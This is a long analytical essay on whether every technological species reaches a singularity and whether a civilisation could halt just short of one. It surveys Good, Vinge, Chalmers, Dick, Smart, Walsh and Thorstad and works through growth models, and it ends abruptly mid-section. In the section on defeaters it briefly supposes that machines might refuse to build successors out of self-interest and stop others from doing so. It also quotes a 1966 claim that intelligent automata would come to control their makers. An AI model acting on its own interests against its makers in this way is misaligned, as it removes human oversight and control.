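# Is a technological singularity the universal fate of intelligent species, and could a civilisation stop just short of one?

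## The question and the kinds of singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology, especially machine intelligence, advances beyond its makers' ability to understand or control it. Most writers treat it as something that may happen to humanity. Some claim more broadly that any species able to build advanced technology will eventually build minds greater than its own. Others reply that a civilisation could see the event coming and deliberately stop short of it.

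Do technological species generally reach a singularity, and could one of them stop just short of it and remain there? A technological species here means one that builds cumulative technology, with each generation adding to what it inherited, at least to the level of radio and computers. Humanity is the only known example, which limits every kind of evidence on both questions.

The view that a singularity is the fate of intelligent species can take three forms, some much harder to defend than others. The strong claim is that all technological species reach one. A single species that destroyed itself with nuclear weapons fifty years after its first radio broadcast would refute it. The weak claim is that most of them do, which only a count of many civilisations could settle. The conditional claim covers only species that survive and keep developing, so the nuclear case does not refute it. But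 this claim is true by definition if "keep developing" means "keep developing until the machines take over the thinking". It is informative only if development means something else, such as continued progress in science and engineering at large.

The answer to the second question affects the answer to the first. If one civilisation stopped just short of a singularity and stayed there for ten million years, the strong claim would be false, but the weak claim could still be true. The conditional claim would depend on whether a civilisation that keeps improving its medicine and telescopes, but refuses to build greater minds, still counts as developing. It seems odd to say that it doesn't, and if it does, a lasting stop is a counterexample to the conditional claim.

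Restraint here means that a civilisation deliberately stays below a threshold it could cross. The threshold is the level of capability past which the singularity in question can no longer be stopped. A species that stays below it because it never worked out how to build computers, or because it ran out of metal, has not shown restraint.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary. Ulam (1957), a mathematician at Los Alamos, drafted a memoir of his friend John von Neumann and recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's. The passage follows a remark by von Neumann that people might one day lose interest in abstract science, and it does not mention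 thinking machines. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam did not explain whether he meant the phrase in this technical sense.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises faster and faster. His ultraintelligent machine is close to what later writers call a superintelligence, a mind (probably artificial)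 that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. For another species, the natural comparison would be with its own best minds.

Good's argument has a gap. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvements may be small, and they may not arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. The tenth redesign might take longer than the ninth because the easy gains have gone. Whether the loop explodes or stalls depends on a quantity that Good did not estimate. Good also did not advocate restraint. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

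In the same year the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, who worked on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), put the matter in terms of civilisations in general. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, quotes his warning that "profound crises lie in wait for a developing civilization". He thought one of them might prove fatal, and gave the creation of artificial intelligent beings as an example. SETI researchers had a practical reason to think about how civilisations end, because radio telescopes will find nobody if civilisations are usually short-lived. In 1961 the American astronomer Frank Drake had presented an equation for the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, and its last factor, L, is how long such a civilisation lasts.

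They have found nobody. The conflict between expecting other civilisations to exist and seeing no sign of them is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. One family of explanations involves a Great Filter, meaning one or more steps that stop nearly all matter from becoming a civilisation visible across space. The filter may lie in humanity's past, for instance at the origin of life, or in its future. Shklovsky's crisis would be a future filter.

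Some SETI researchers have proposed a more cheerful form of universality. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, argued that most intelligence in the universe has probably passed beyond biology, because cultural evolution has had so long to work elsewhere. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute reasoned that people developed AI so soon after radio that any aliens astronomers are likely to detect should have developed it too. This assumes that the interval was similarly short for other species. Charbonneau gives a historical reason for caution. In the 1960s, SETI scientists worried about nuclear war and imagined a galaxy of civilisations that had destroyed themselves. Scientists anxious about AI now expect to find AI. Her observation doesn't refute anyone, but it does make agreement among SETI scientists weaker evidence than it looks, since they draw their expectations from the same few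 decades on the same planet.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and novelist, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, he predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He listed several routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the brain. He also asked whether the singularity could be avoided.

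The first part of Vinge's answer is that a singularity may be impossible. Roger Penrose and John Searle had argued against machine minds, and some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, which would have left the computers of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Vinge predicted that if the sceptics were right, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement.

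Later claims that the singularity is universal draw on the second part, Vinge's view that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This argument assumes that there are several rival parties, that each gains from moving ahead, and that none can police the rest. Vinge himself traced the inevitability partly to the natural competitiveness of humans. His argument therefore doesn't cover a species under a single durable government, or one whose members care little for advantage over each other. The only bans he mentioned came from fiction, so he offered no evidence of how real ones had fared.

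Seventeen years later, Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept his dates but worded his claim more carefully, calling the singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. That is nearly the conditional claim, applied to one species. He also stressed the number of possible routes. Hundreds of thousands of researchers work on AI, closer human-computer interfaces, networks and embedded sensors, many without knowing that they belong to one enterprise. If several of these routes lead to superhuman minds, a civilisation that wants to stop short of a singularity has to block all of them.

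### Nine meanings and three schools

In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to announce that a singularity was under way. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* collects their statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke in May of standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk wrote on 22 July that it had arrived, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed three days later. In an essay the year before, Altman had claimed only a "larval version" of self-improvement, which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports a complaint by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that none of the claimants had defined the term.

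Definitions are not scarce. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, went through the literature and found nine meanings:

1. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster and carries the economy and society along with it. Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.
2. Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of the next tools.
3. Intelligence explosion: Good's loop, in which smarter systems make themselves smarter still.
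4. Emergence of superintelligence: minds greater than human ones come into existence, at whatever speed.
5. Prediction horizon: change becomes so fast, or the new minds so superior, that nobody beforehand can foresee what follows. Sandberg credits Vinge with this one.
6. Phase transition: society passes into a new form of organisation, as when artificial minds succeed biological ones or individuals merge into a superorganism.
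7. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises the payoffs and the instability together, until a crisis forces a different dynamic.
8. Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when acceleration turns into deceleration.
9. Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think this plausible.

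Each kind can also be local, a takeoff by one small group, or global, a shift of the whole economy. It can run on the timescale of computers or of history. A civilisation trying to prevent a local takeoff lasting a week would need quite different institutions from one facing a global change over two centuries.

Whether a singularity is universal also depends on which meaning is used. If it means accelerating change, the claim that every intelligent species goes through one is close to true by definition, and not very interesting. A species that went from stone tools to radio in a small fraction of the time that biological evolution needed has almost certainly gone through some acceleration. This does not imply that the species will build a mind greater than its own. Writers who list examples of acceleration and then conclude that every intelligent species will create superintelligence have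 switched from one meaning of singularity to another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. The Accelerating Change school's core claim is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to the near future. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. The Event Horizon school's core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind, and its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school's core claim is Good's closed loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that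 the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other but the strong claims are incompatible. For example, extending the present trend in computing to 2099 involves predicting what a superhuman mind will do, which is impossible under the strong Event Horizon claim. It also assumes that progress will keep its human pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim.

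The Sapience Project, a think tank in London, later tried to find common ground. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that careful accounts share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Discontinuity is the most open to dispute; the physicist Eric Chaisson, for instance, accepts the other two but sees no special break. Eden also found that "singularity" covers two scenarios, one in which machines become superintelligent and one in which humans amplify themselves. A species that tries to stop short of a singularity by ruling out superintelligent machines may therefore still reach one if it keeps improving its own brains.

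### When growth reaches infinity

Ihor Kendiukhov, an economist at Humboldt University of Berlin, distinguishes weak from strong singularities in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020). A weak singularity occurs when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong one when machine intelligence tends to infinity within a finite time. These terms are unrelated to the strengths of the universality claim. Anything that reached a strong singularity would already have reached a weak one, but a weak singularity need not lead to a strong one.

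The first kind does not require acceleration. In the simplest model, which Sandberg gives, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low start and eventually overtakes it. This may well startle observers, since they pay little attention to differences between machines that are all far less intelligent than they are. Even if AI progress never speeds up, therefore, only a ceiling on machine intelligence would keep machines below their makers.

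The second kind, a finite-time singularity, needs a particular sort of growth. Let x be the level of technology or intelligence and let it grow as

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

where k sets the pace and e measures the returns. The growth rate in per cent per year is proportional to x^e. With e = 0 the percentage never changes. With e above zero, every gain in x raises the percentage as well. With e below zero, growth continues but the percentage falls.

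For positive e the equation can be solved by moving all the x terms to one side and integrating. This gives

x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − e·k·t

where x0 is the starting level. The right-hand side shrinks steadily as time passes. When it reaches zero, x is infinite, and that happens at

t* = 1/(e·k·x0^e)

If x0 = 1 and k = 0.03, growth begins at 3 per cent a year. With e = 0, x grows exponentially, doubling about every 23 years for ever, and is finite at every date. With e = 1, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3 and the next 4.2, and infinitely many doublings fit into the first 33.3 years. In that case x reaches 1,000 twelve days before the singularity and a million about 18 minutes before it. With e = 0.1, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the one before it, and the singularity arrives after 333 years.

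A civilisation with e = 0.1 would have trouble noticing that its growth was faster than exponential. Its first doubling takes 22.3 years, against 23.1 for the exponential, and real economic data are too noisy to distinguish the two over one doubling. After 167 years x has passed 1,000, and the singularity is another 167 years away.

Halving k in the formula doubles the wait for a singularity but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, a civilisation has to bring e down to zero or below, so that gains in capability no longer raise the percentage rate at which capability grows. A chain reaction of the kind Yudkowsky described doesn't necessarily produce a singularity. If each improvement triggers two more and every round takes a year, growth is only exponential. If the number triggered by each improvement rises every round but rounds still take a year, growth is faster than exponential, yet capability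 remains finite at every date. Capability becomes infinite in finite time only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period.

Kendiukhov applies the case e = 1 to AI. He uses processor performance as a measure of machine intelligence, assumes it doubles every 18 months, and sets the human level at 100 times the machines' starting level. The machines reach the human level after about 10 years and take over the engineering, and the curve reaches infinity 2.2 years later. The numbers are very crude, and he offers them only as an illustration. He notes that a tenfold error in the human level moves the date by less than five years. The result is far more sensitive to e. If e = 0.1 and the growth rate is the same when the machines take over the engineering, the curve takes about 22 years from then to reach infinity, and if e = 0 it never does.

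A small change to a growth equation can determine whether growth stays finite. Sandberg reports work by the roboticist Hans Moravec on growth slightly faster than exponential. If dx/dt = x(1 + log x), x grows double-exponentially, which is extremely fast but finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, x reaches infinity in finite time. No measurement of a real economy or laboratory could distinguish the two equations, so nobody can infer from data that growth will literally reach infinity.

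Physics rules out a literal infinity for every species. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and whatever depends on material resources must eventually slow to that pace. Some economists have gone further and accepted only equations that never reach infinity, which leaves the pure exponential. Sandberg objects that a model can be right about the period ahead without holding for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists take them to mark where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth model likewise indicates that some other process will take over before the predicted date.

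Mental capital that is cheap to copy might set e above zero, since an engineer takes decades to raise and train, while a trained program can be duplicated in the time it takes to copy the software. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) concluded from the whole family of models that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, and he regarded this conclusion as fairly solid. He added that very rapid growth becomes likely once such copying is cheap.

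An early model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI theory, has this feature and also includes a budget. The community of computer scientists, human and artificial, grows with the money spent on AI, and its size determines how fast computing gets cheaper. In Sandberg's worked version, the singularity comes less than five years after machines reach near-human ability. With a tenth of the spending it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth, after about 21. Only a budget of zero prevents it. This is a toy model, but it quantifies a difficulty for restraint, since partial measures delay a singularity without preventing it where the feedback is strong enough.

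### What "just short" could mean

A civilisation can stop just short of a singularity only if there is a threshold to stop at, the civilisation can tell how far away that threshold is, and it can remain in a state short of the threshold. The kinds of singularity differ in how far they meet these conditions.

One kind of singularity is a prediction horizon, the time beyond which forecasts are useless. In one version that Sandberg describes, small errors in what people know about an economy grow exponentially. If they grow at rate λ, forecasts become useless after a time equal to ln(tolerable error ÷ initial error) ÷ λ. This horizon stays the same distance ahead as time passes, so a civilisation cannot stop just short of it, though it can forecast further ahead by measuring better or making its economy less chaotic. In Vinge's version, the horizon is the creation of minds that their makers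 cannot predict, so stopping short of it just means not creating those minds.

The inflexion point, where an S-shaped curve rises fastest, comes when knowledge reaches half of its final ceiling, which nobody knows beforehand. Worse, a civilisation that accelerates and then brakes to stay short of the inflexion point creates one by braking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay dismissed this meaning of singularity for a different reason, that no consequences follow from it.

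A civilisation could stop short of an intelligence explosion by preventing the feedback loop from closing. How it would do so depends on the kind of loop. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, distinguishes an explosion driven by software improvements alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI to drive chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only the training of new models, while the production loop requires building factories. Inspectors can count factories, but better software leaves no such trace, so a civilisation facing a software explosion would have less time to act and less to inspect.

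The remaining kind of singularity is superintelligence itself, at whatever speed it comes. A civilisation crosses this line when it has machines, or altered members of its species, that far surpass the best unaltered minds in nearly everything. We can describe a civilisation that has computers and capable AI but stays below the line, and ask whether it would last. However, it is hard to know where the line is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in remarks that The Week reprinted, compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing any change but is cut off from the rest of the universe for good. If the point of no return for superintelligence also comes some way before anything visibly superhuman, a civilisation that wants to avoid superintelligence will have to stop well short of it.

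From here on, "singularity" without a qualifier means the arrival of superintelligence, with or without an intelligence explosion beforehand. This is the only meaning for which we can ask both questions about any species and for which they might have an answer.

| Type | What runs away | Could it happen to any species? | What "staying just short" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | The ability of artificial or altered minds, relative to the species that made them | Yes, if the species can build computers or alter brains and its own minds are well below the physical limit | Keeping all minds below a stated level; clear in principle, hard to measure |
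| Intelligence explosion | The speed at which AI improves AI | Only where each round of improvement makes the next one fast or large enough | Keeping the loop open, for example by limiting automated AI research or the supply of chips |
| Finite-time singularity | The value of x in a growth equation | Not literally; increasing returns could bring any species to the change of regime that it signals | Breaking the feedback so that e falls to zero or below; a lower k only delays the date |
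| Prediction horizon | Nothing; foresight fails | Yes, every species with imperfect knowledge has one | No clear sense, since the horizon moves with the observer |
| Inflexion point | Nothing in the long run; change peaks and then slows | Yes, wherever growth speeds up and later slows down | No clear sense, since braking creates the inflexion point |

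## Theoretical arguments that every technological species reaches superintelligence

The most careful argument for the arrival of superintelligence concerns humans alone. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's reasoning into premises, so that anyone who doubts the conclusion can say where the argument fails. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

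1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers deliberately did not define it as anything that prevents a singularity, because the argument would then show only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

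Chalmers's main support for the equivalence premise is brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce roughly how the brain's owner behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts obey laws, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation that behaves like an intelligent person counts as AI. Penrose held that the brain exploits quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that if nature contains such processes, engineers could build them into an artificial system. Searle held that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside and judges intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine that acted like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. He does not entirely rule out that something nonphysical helps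 to run the brain and could not be copied, but he sees little evidence for it.

Chalmers also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence might have evolved on only a tiny fraction of planets. Any species that evolved it would still find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, so it could infer little from its own existence about how hard intelligence is to produce. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to his critics, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested the premise on emulation. He guessed that simulating brain cells and their connections would take until about the end of this century, that the rest of the brain's structure would take another century, and that a body and surroundings would take a century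 more.

For the extension premise to hold, engineers need an extendible method of creating AI, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. Machine learning looks more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers expects engineers either to reach AI by an extendible method or to use emulations to find one.

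The amplification premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they never get more than about 21 per cent above the first. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

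Chalmers's argument also does not depend on intelligence being a single quantity. It requires some capacity that helps to increase itself, such as programming ability, and that correlates with other capacities people care about, such as scientific reasoning.

Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build the machines or a desire to prevent them. People might lose interest as the technology gets closer, or governments might use law, money or force to stop the work. The machines might also refuse to build successors, either because they were designed that way or because successors would not be in their interests, and they might prevent anyone else from doing so. A civilisation would then stop between AI+ and AI++. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, although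 he thinks it is not obvious that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. The philosopher Prinz (2013) summarised Chalmers's view of superintelligence as "likely, but not quite inevitable".

### From one species to all

The three premises contain no reference to hands, primates, markets or Earth. They use humans only as a standard of comparison, and another species could substitute its own average and most intelligent members. A brain with a different chemistry would still be a physical system whose parts obey laws. The emulation argument also applies however unlikely a species' evolution was, because the species already has brains to copy.

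The estimated time to superintelligence depends on human traits. Centuries may be a fair guess for a species with human brains and laboratories, but a species whose brains were a thousand times as intricate, or one that lived under water and found electronics difficult, might need much longer. This hardly affects the claim that every technological species reaches superintelligence, because that claim has no deadline.

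A more serious assumption is that humans have reached a takeoff point, where they are intelligent enough to build something more intelligent than themselves. Another species might have developed radio through ten million years of trial and error, even though its members were poor at abstract design. Perhaps it would build minds more intelligent than its own in the same slow way, but Chalmers's argument for a human takeoff would not apply to it, because that argument rests on what humans can do with programs and simulations.

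"Absent defeaters" is the hardest part to apply to other species, because disasters depend on the planet and its weapons, and motives depend on the species. If each technological species independently had a 1 per cent chance of meeting a permanent defeater, the chance that a thousand species would all avoid one would be about 1 in 23,000. So even if Chalmers is right about every premise, it doesn't follow that all technological species reach a singularity. That would need a further argument that permanent defeaters don't occur anywhere.

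Defeaters may not be independent, and Prinz suggested one that could affect a great many species together. He argued that if singularities are common, superintelligent beings probably run so many simulated worlds that most civilisations live in one, and the simulators may destroy each civilisation before it becomes powerful enough to threaten them. Chalmers answered that the simulators would probably leave most simulations running unobserved and would have little to fear from those. The exchange is very speculative, but Prinz's scenario is one way a defeater could be common because singularities are common.

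### Arguments made for every species

Several writers have skipped the human case or generalised quickly from it to other species. Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019), in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, reviewed the growth of computing power, programs' victories over the best human chess and Go players, and the prospect of quantum computers. They concluded that a singularity "now seems inevitable" on Earth within the foreseeable future. Many other intelligent species, if they exist, should be older than humanity, so they may have passed their own singularities long ago.

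All the evidence in this argument comes from one planet. It also supports only something less than superintelligence, since Gale and colleagues define the singularity as the point where computers catch up with the human brain. They conclude from comparing animals that programming matters at least as much as size, which counts against relying on raw capacity. Elephants have more than twice as many neurons as humans, and bees navigate, communicate and build with about a million.

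They wrote only that older species "may" have passed a singularity, a much weaker claim than the one they made about Earth. Age gives a species time to build greater minds, but also time to destroy itself or decide against building them. To show that older species must have passed a singularity, someone would have to explain why they would all use their time to build such minds.

Steven Dick (2003) proposed an Intelligence Principle in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* to explain why the universe would be postbiological. It holds that cultures evolve mainly through the pursuit of more knowledge and greater intelligence. In Dick's words, "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A society that can improve its intelligence will do so, or put itself at risk by refusing. Dick estimated that the oldest civilisations could be between 1.7 and 8 billion years old, and that a civilisation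 would almost certainly become postbiological if it lasted more than 1,000 years after entering the computer age.

Dick acknowledged that little supports the principle. He reviewed the theories of cultural evolution, found none that could predict the future even of human culture, and said that this left him to extrapolate current trends. His evidence is that people and societies pursue education, information and technology because these bring advantages. These pursuits increase knowledge, but by his own account the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, so human history contains no example of a society that had the chance to raise the intelligence of the species and took it.

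His strongest support is natural selection. He thinks *Homo sapiens* displaced other hominids through greater intelligence, and expects the same to hold in cultural evolution. The principle could then be true even if most societies would prefer not to increase their intelligence, because those that did would replace the others. Like Vinge's argument from competition, this doesn't cover a species under one lasting government, whose nearest rivals may be thousands of light years away. A proponent can reply that rivals also arise inside a government's territory, as firms, factions or ambitious individuals, but the argument then depends on how well such a government can police them, which the principle doesn't address.

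Dick also considered that moral objections might slow the technology down, since replacing the species is a much graver matter than the questions that already divide societies. He answered that such objections may lose their force over the longer term "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself". This reasoning is circular because it uses the principle to dismiss moral resistance, which would itself be evidence against the principle. A better answer is that resistance would have to succeed in every century, since a single lapse would be enough for the technology to be developed.

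From these assumptions, Dick calculated that only one civilisation in a million is biological, because the biological phase lasts about 1,000 years and intelligence has had about a billion years to develop. Even a few exceptions would greatly increase this figure. If 1 per cent of civilisations remained biological for the whole billion years, about one in a hundred would be biological at any time, 10,000 times Dick's figure. If civilisations typically lasted only 10,000 years, one in ten would be biological, even if they all made the transition after 1,000 years.

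In a 1966 work that Dick quotes, MacGowan and Ordway wrote that any biological society developing highly intelligent automata must resign itself to being completely controlled by them. They thought a society could avoid this only by keeping the machines well below its own intellectual level and destroying them or clearing their memories at regular intervals. They did not think that a society had to develop highly intelligent automata.

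The futurist John Smart goes further than Dick. *The transcension hypothesis* (Smart, 2012) starts from biology's distinction between evolution, which is mostly unpredictable, and development, such as the growth of an embryo, which reliably leads to the same result. Smart proposes that the universe has both kinds of process and that advanced intelligence is a product of development. Every sufficiently advanced civilisation would then move into ever denser, smaller and more efficient domains of space, time, energy and matter, and finally into something like a black hole, which he regards as an ideal place to compute. On this view, a civilisation that resisted would be a developmental failure, which is very rare late in an organism's life cycle.

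The analogy depends heavily on cosmology. Embryos develop reliably because they inherit genes that selection has refined over many generations. For civilisations to develop reliably in the same sense, there would have to have been earlier universes that passed something on to later ones. Smart accepts this in a later essay for the website Centauri Dreams, and makes his case conditional on the universe replicating itself, as some cosmologists believe. He calls postbiological life "an inevitable development" on Earthlike planets, but adds that little science today could prove or disprove such beliefs.

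A reader of the essay objected that development may only look reliable because defective embryos die early and go unnoticed. Smart replied that mature organisms really are more stable, because their regulatory networks have had time to form, but agreed that an embryo's survival is very uncertain. If civilisations resemble embryos, many of them may die young, so even on Smart's own analogy only those that survive to maturity reach the common destination.

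To its credit, the hypothesis makes predictions. Every civilisation should stop leaking radio signals as it enters its singularity, and planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where civilisations are older. An absence of signals would only weakly support the hypothesis, because a galaxy with no civilisations would be just as quiet.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, as stated in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that a civilisation will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. The conjecture does not rely on purpose or cosmic life cycles. The order of inventions may vary and particular devices may never appear, but the long-run capabilities are the same. They would include superintelligence if it is possible. Fisher and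 Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, note that Bostrom made his forecast of a posthuman future conditional on current technological trends continuing indefinitely and on superintelligence proving feasible. He considered both conditions likely but not guaranteed.

A civilisation that banned greater minds but kept developing everything else would be a counterexample to both this conjecture and the conditional claim. Using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is therefore circular.

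That civilisation would probably still struggle to maintain its ban, because better computers, brain scans and mathematics would make superintelligence easier to build every century, until a small group could do it. To prevent this, the civilisation would have to restrict the neighbouring fields as well. The more fields it restricted, the closer it would come to the general halt in technological development that Bostrom's condition excludes.

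### Whether improvement runs out

The most common objections to a singularity concern Good's loop, not the behaviour of civilisations. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, collected several of them in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argued that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He saw no reason why human intelligence should be the tipping point for runaway machine intelligence. He also thought that people who call humans special because they can design new intelligence are assuming what they want to prove.

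Chalmers's best answer to the point about speed is that he treats speed and intelligence as independent. He claims only that a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. On the tipping point, he can say that people already write programs and simulate physical systems, which gives some reason to think that they can build minds, though Walsh is right that this falls short of proof.

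Walsh thought his strongest objection was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but researchers had improved the algorithms, with difficulty, rather than the algorithms improving themselves. This was a fair description in 2016. AI systems have since begun to do part of the research, so researchers can now measure how much these systems speed it up.

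In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, concentrates on growth rates. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has good grounds for expecting them to quickly go far beyond it. He compares research to fishing in a pond that isn't restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Drug companies brought more than 40 approved drugs to market per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers' research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level between 1971 and 2014, and they kept doubling the number of transistors on a circuit about every two years by enormously increasing labour and capital.

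Bottlenecks also limit growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Factories, mines and power stations are hard to speed up a thousandfold, and physics limits how small and how hot a circuit can get. Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers' intelligence had grown by the same factor.

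Thorstad also criticises the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had observed that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. These are good criticisms, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

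A defender can reply that output need not fall with productivity if the number of researchers grows quickly enough, as it did in the chip industry. Machines that can do research and are cheap to copy would increase the number of researchers much faster than universities can. Thorstad accepts that machines might bring more and better research effort, but he argues that the problems get harder whoever works on them, and that even a mild decline in productivity compounds over many rounds of improvement.

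Both critics are arguing about speed, though, and the universality claim requires only that a species reaches superintelligence eventually. Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years and denied only that they would arrive through a runaway process. Thorstad notes that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But 350 years is very short compared with the age of Dick's civilisations. Even with linear growth, as in Sandberg's simplest model, adding 2 per cent of the starting level each year would bring a thousandfold increase in about 50,000 years, a twentieth of the age of a million-year-old civilisation.

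Growth that slows severely enough does prevent superintelligence. With logarithmic growth, each further gain of the same size takes several times as long as the one before, and a thousandfold increase would take far longer than the universe has existed. If the gains halve with every generation, as in Walsh's example, intelligence can never pass a fixed limit. These figures depend on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers and Walsh both point out that a change of scale can turn exponential growth into linear growth, so the thousandfold figure only illustrates how much the shape of the curve matters.

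Walsh's argument about limits bears more directly on the universality claim. He saw no reason to think that the maximum possible intelligence is either close to the human level or far above it. Chalmers answers that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit just recently. This answer is stronger for species in general, because a species begins to build technology soon after it becomes intelligent enough, and culture then changes its way of life much faster than evolution can change its brain. Technological species should therefore tend to start near the lowest level of intelligence that technology requires. Bostrom made this point about humans in *Superintelligence* (2014).

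Walsh also raised computational complexity, noting that some problems become so hard as they grow that even exponential improvements in computing can't keep up, and that others have no general method of solution. But such problems limit the species as well as its machines, and a machine can surpass its makers without solving all of them.

If intelligence had a ceiling just above the level of technological species, the limit would probably follow from physics or computation, so it would stop all of them and refute the universality claim. Wars and bans, by contrast, might stop some civilisations but not others. If the ceiling were high and returns did not fall too steeply, any technological species with enough time could reach superintelligence.

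### From possible to inevitable

Superintelligence is possible for a civilisation if at least one course of events open to it leads there, and inevitable only if they all do. Chalmers's premises concern what intelligent beings are able to build, so they support the possibility. His clause about defeaters allows for courses of events that don't lead there.

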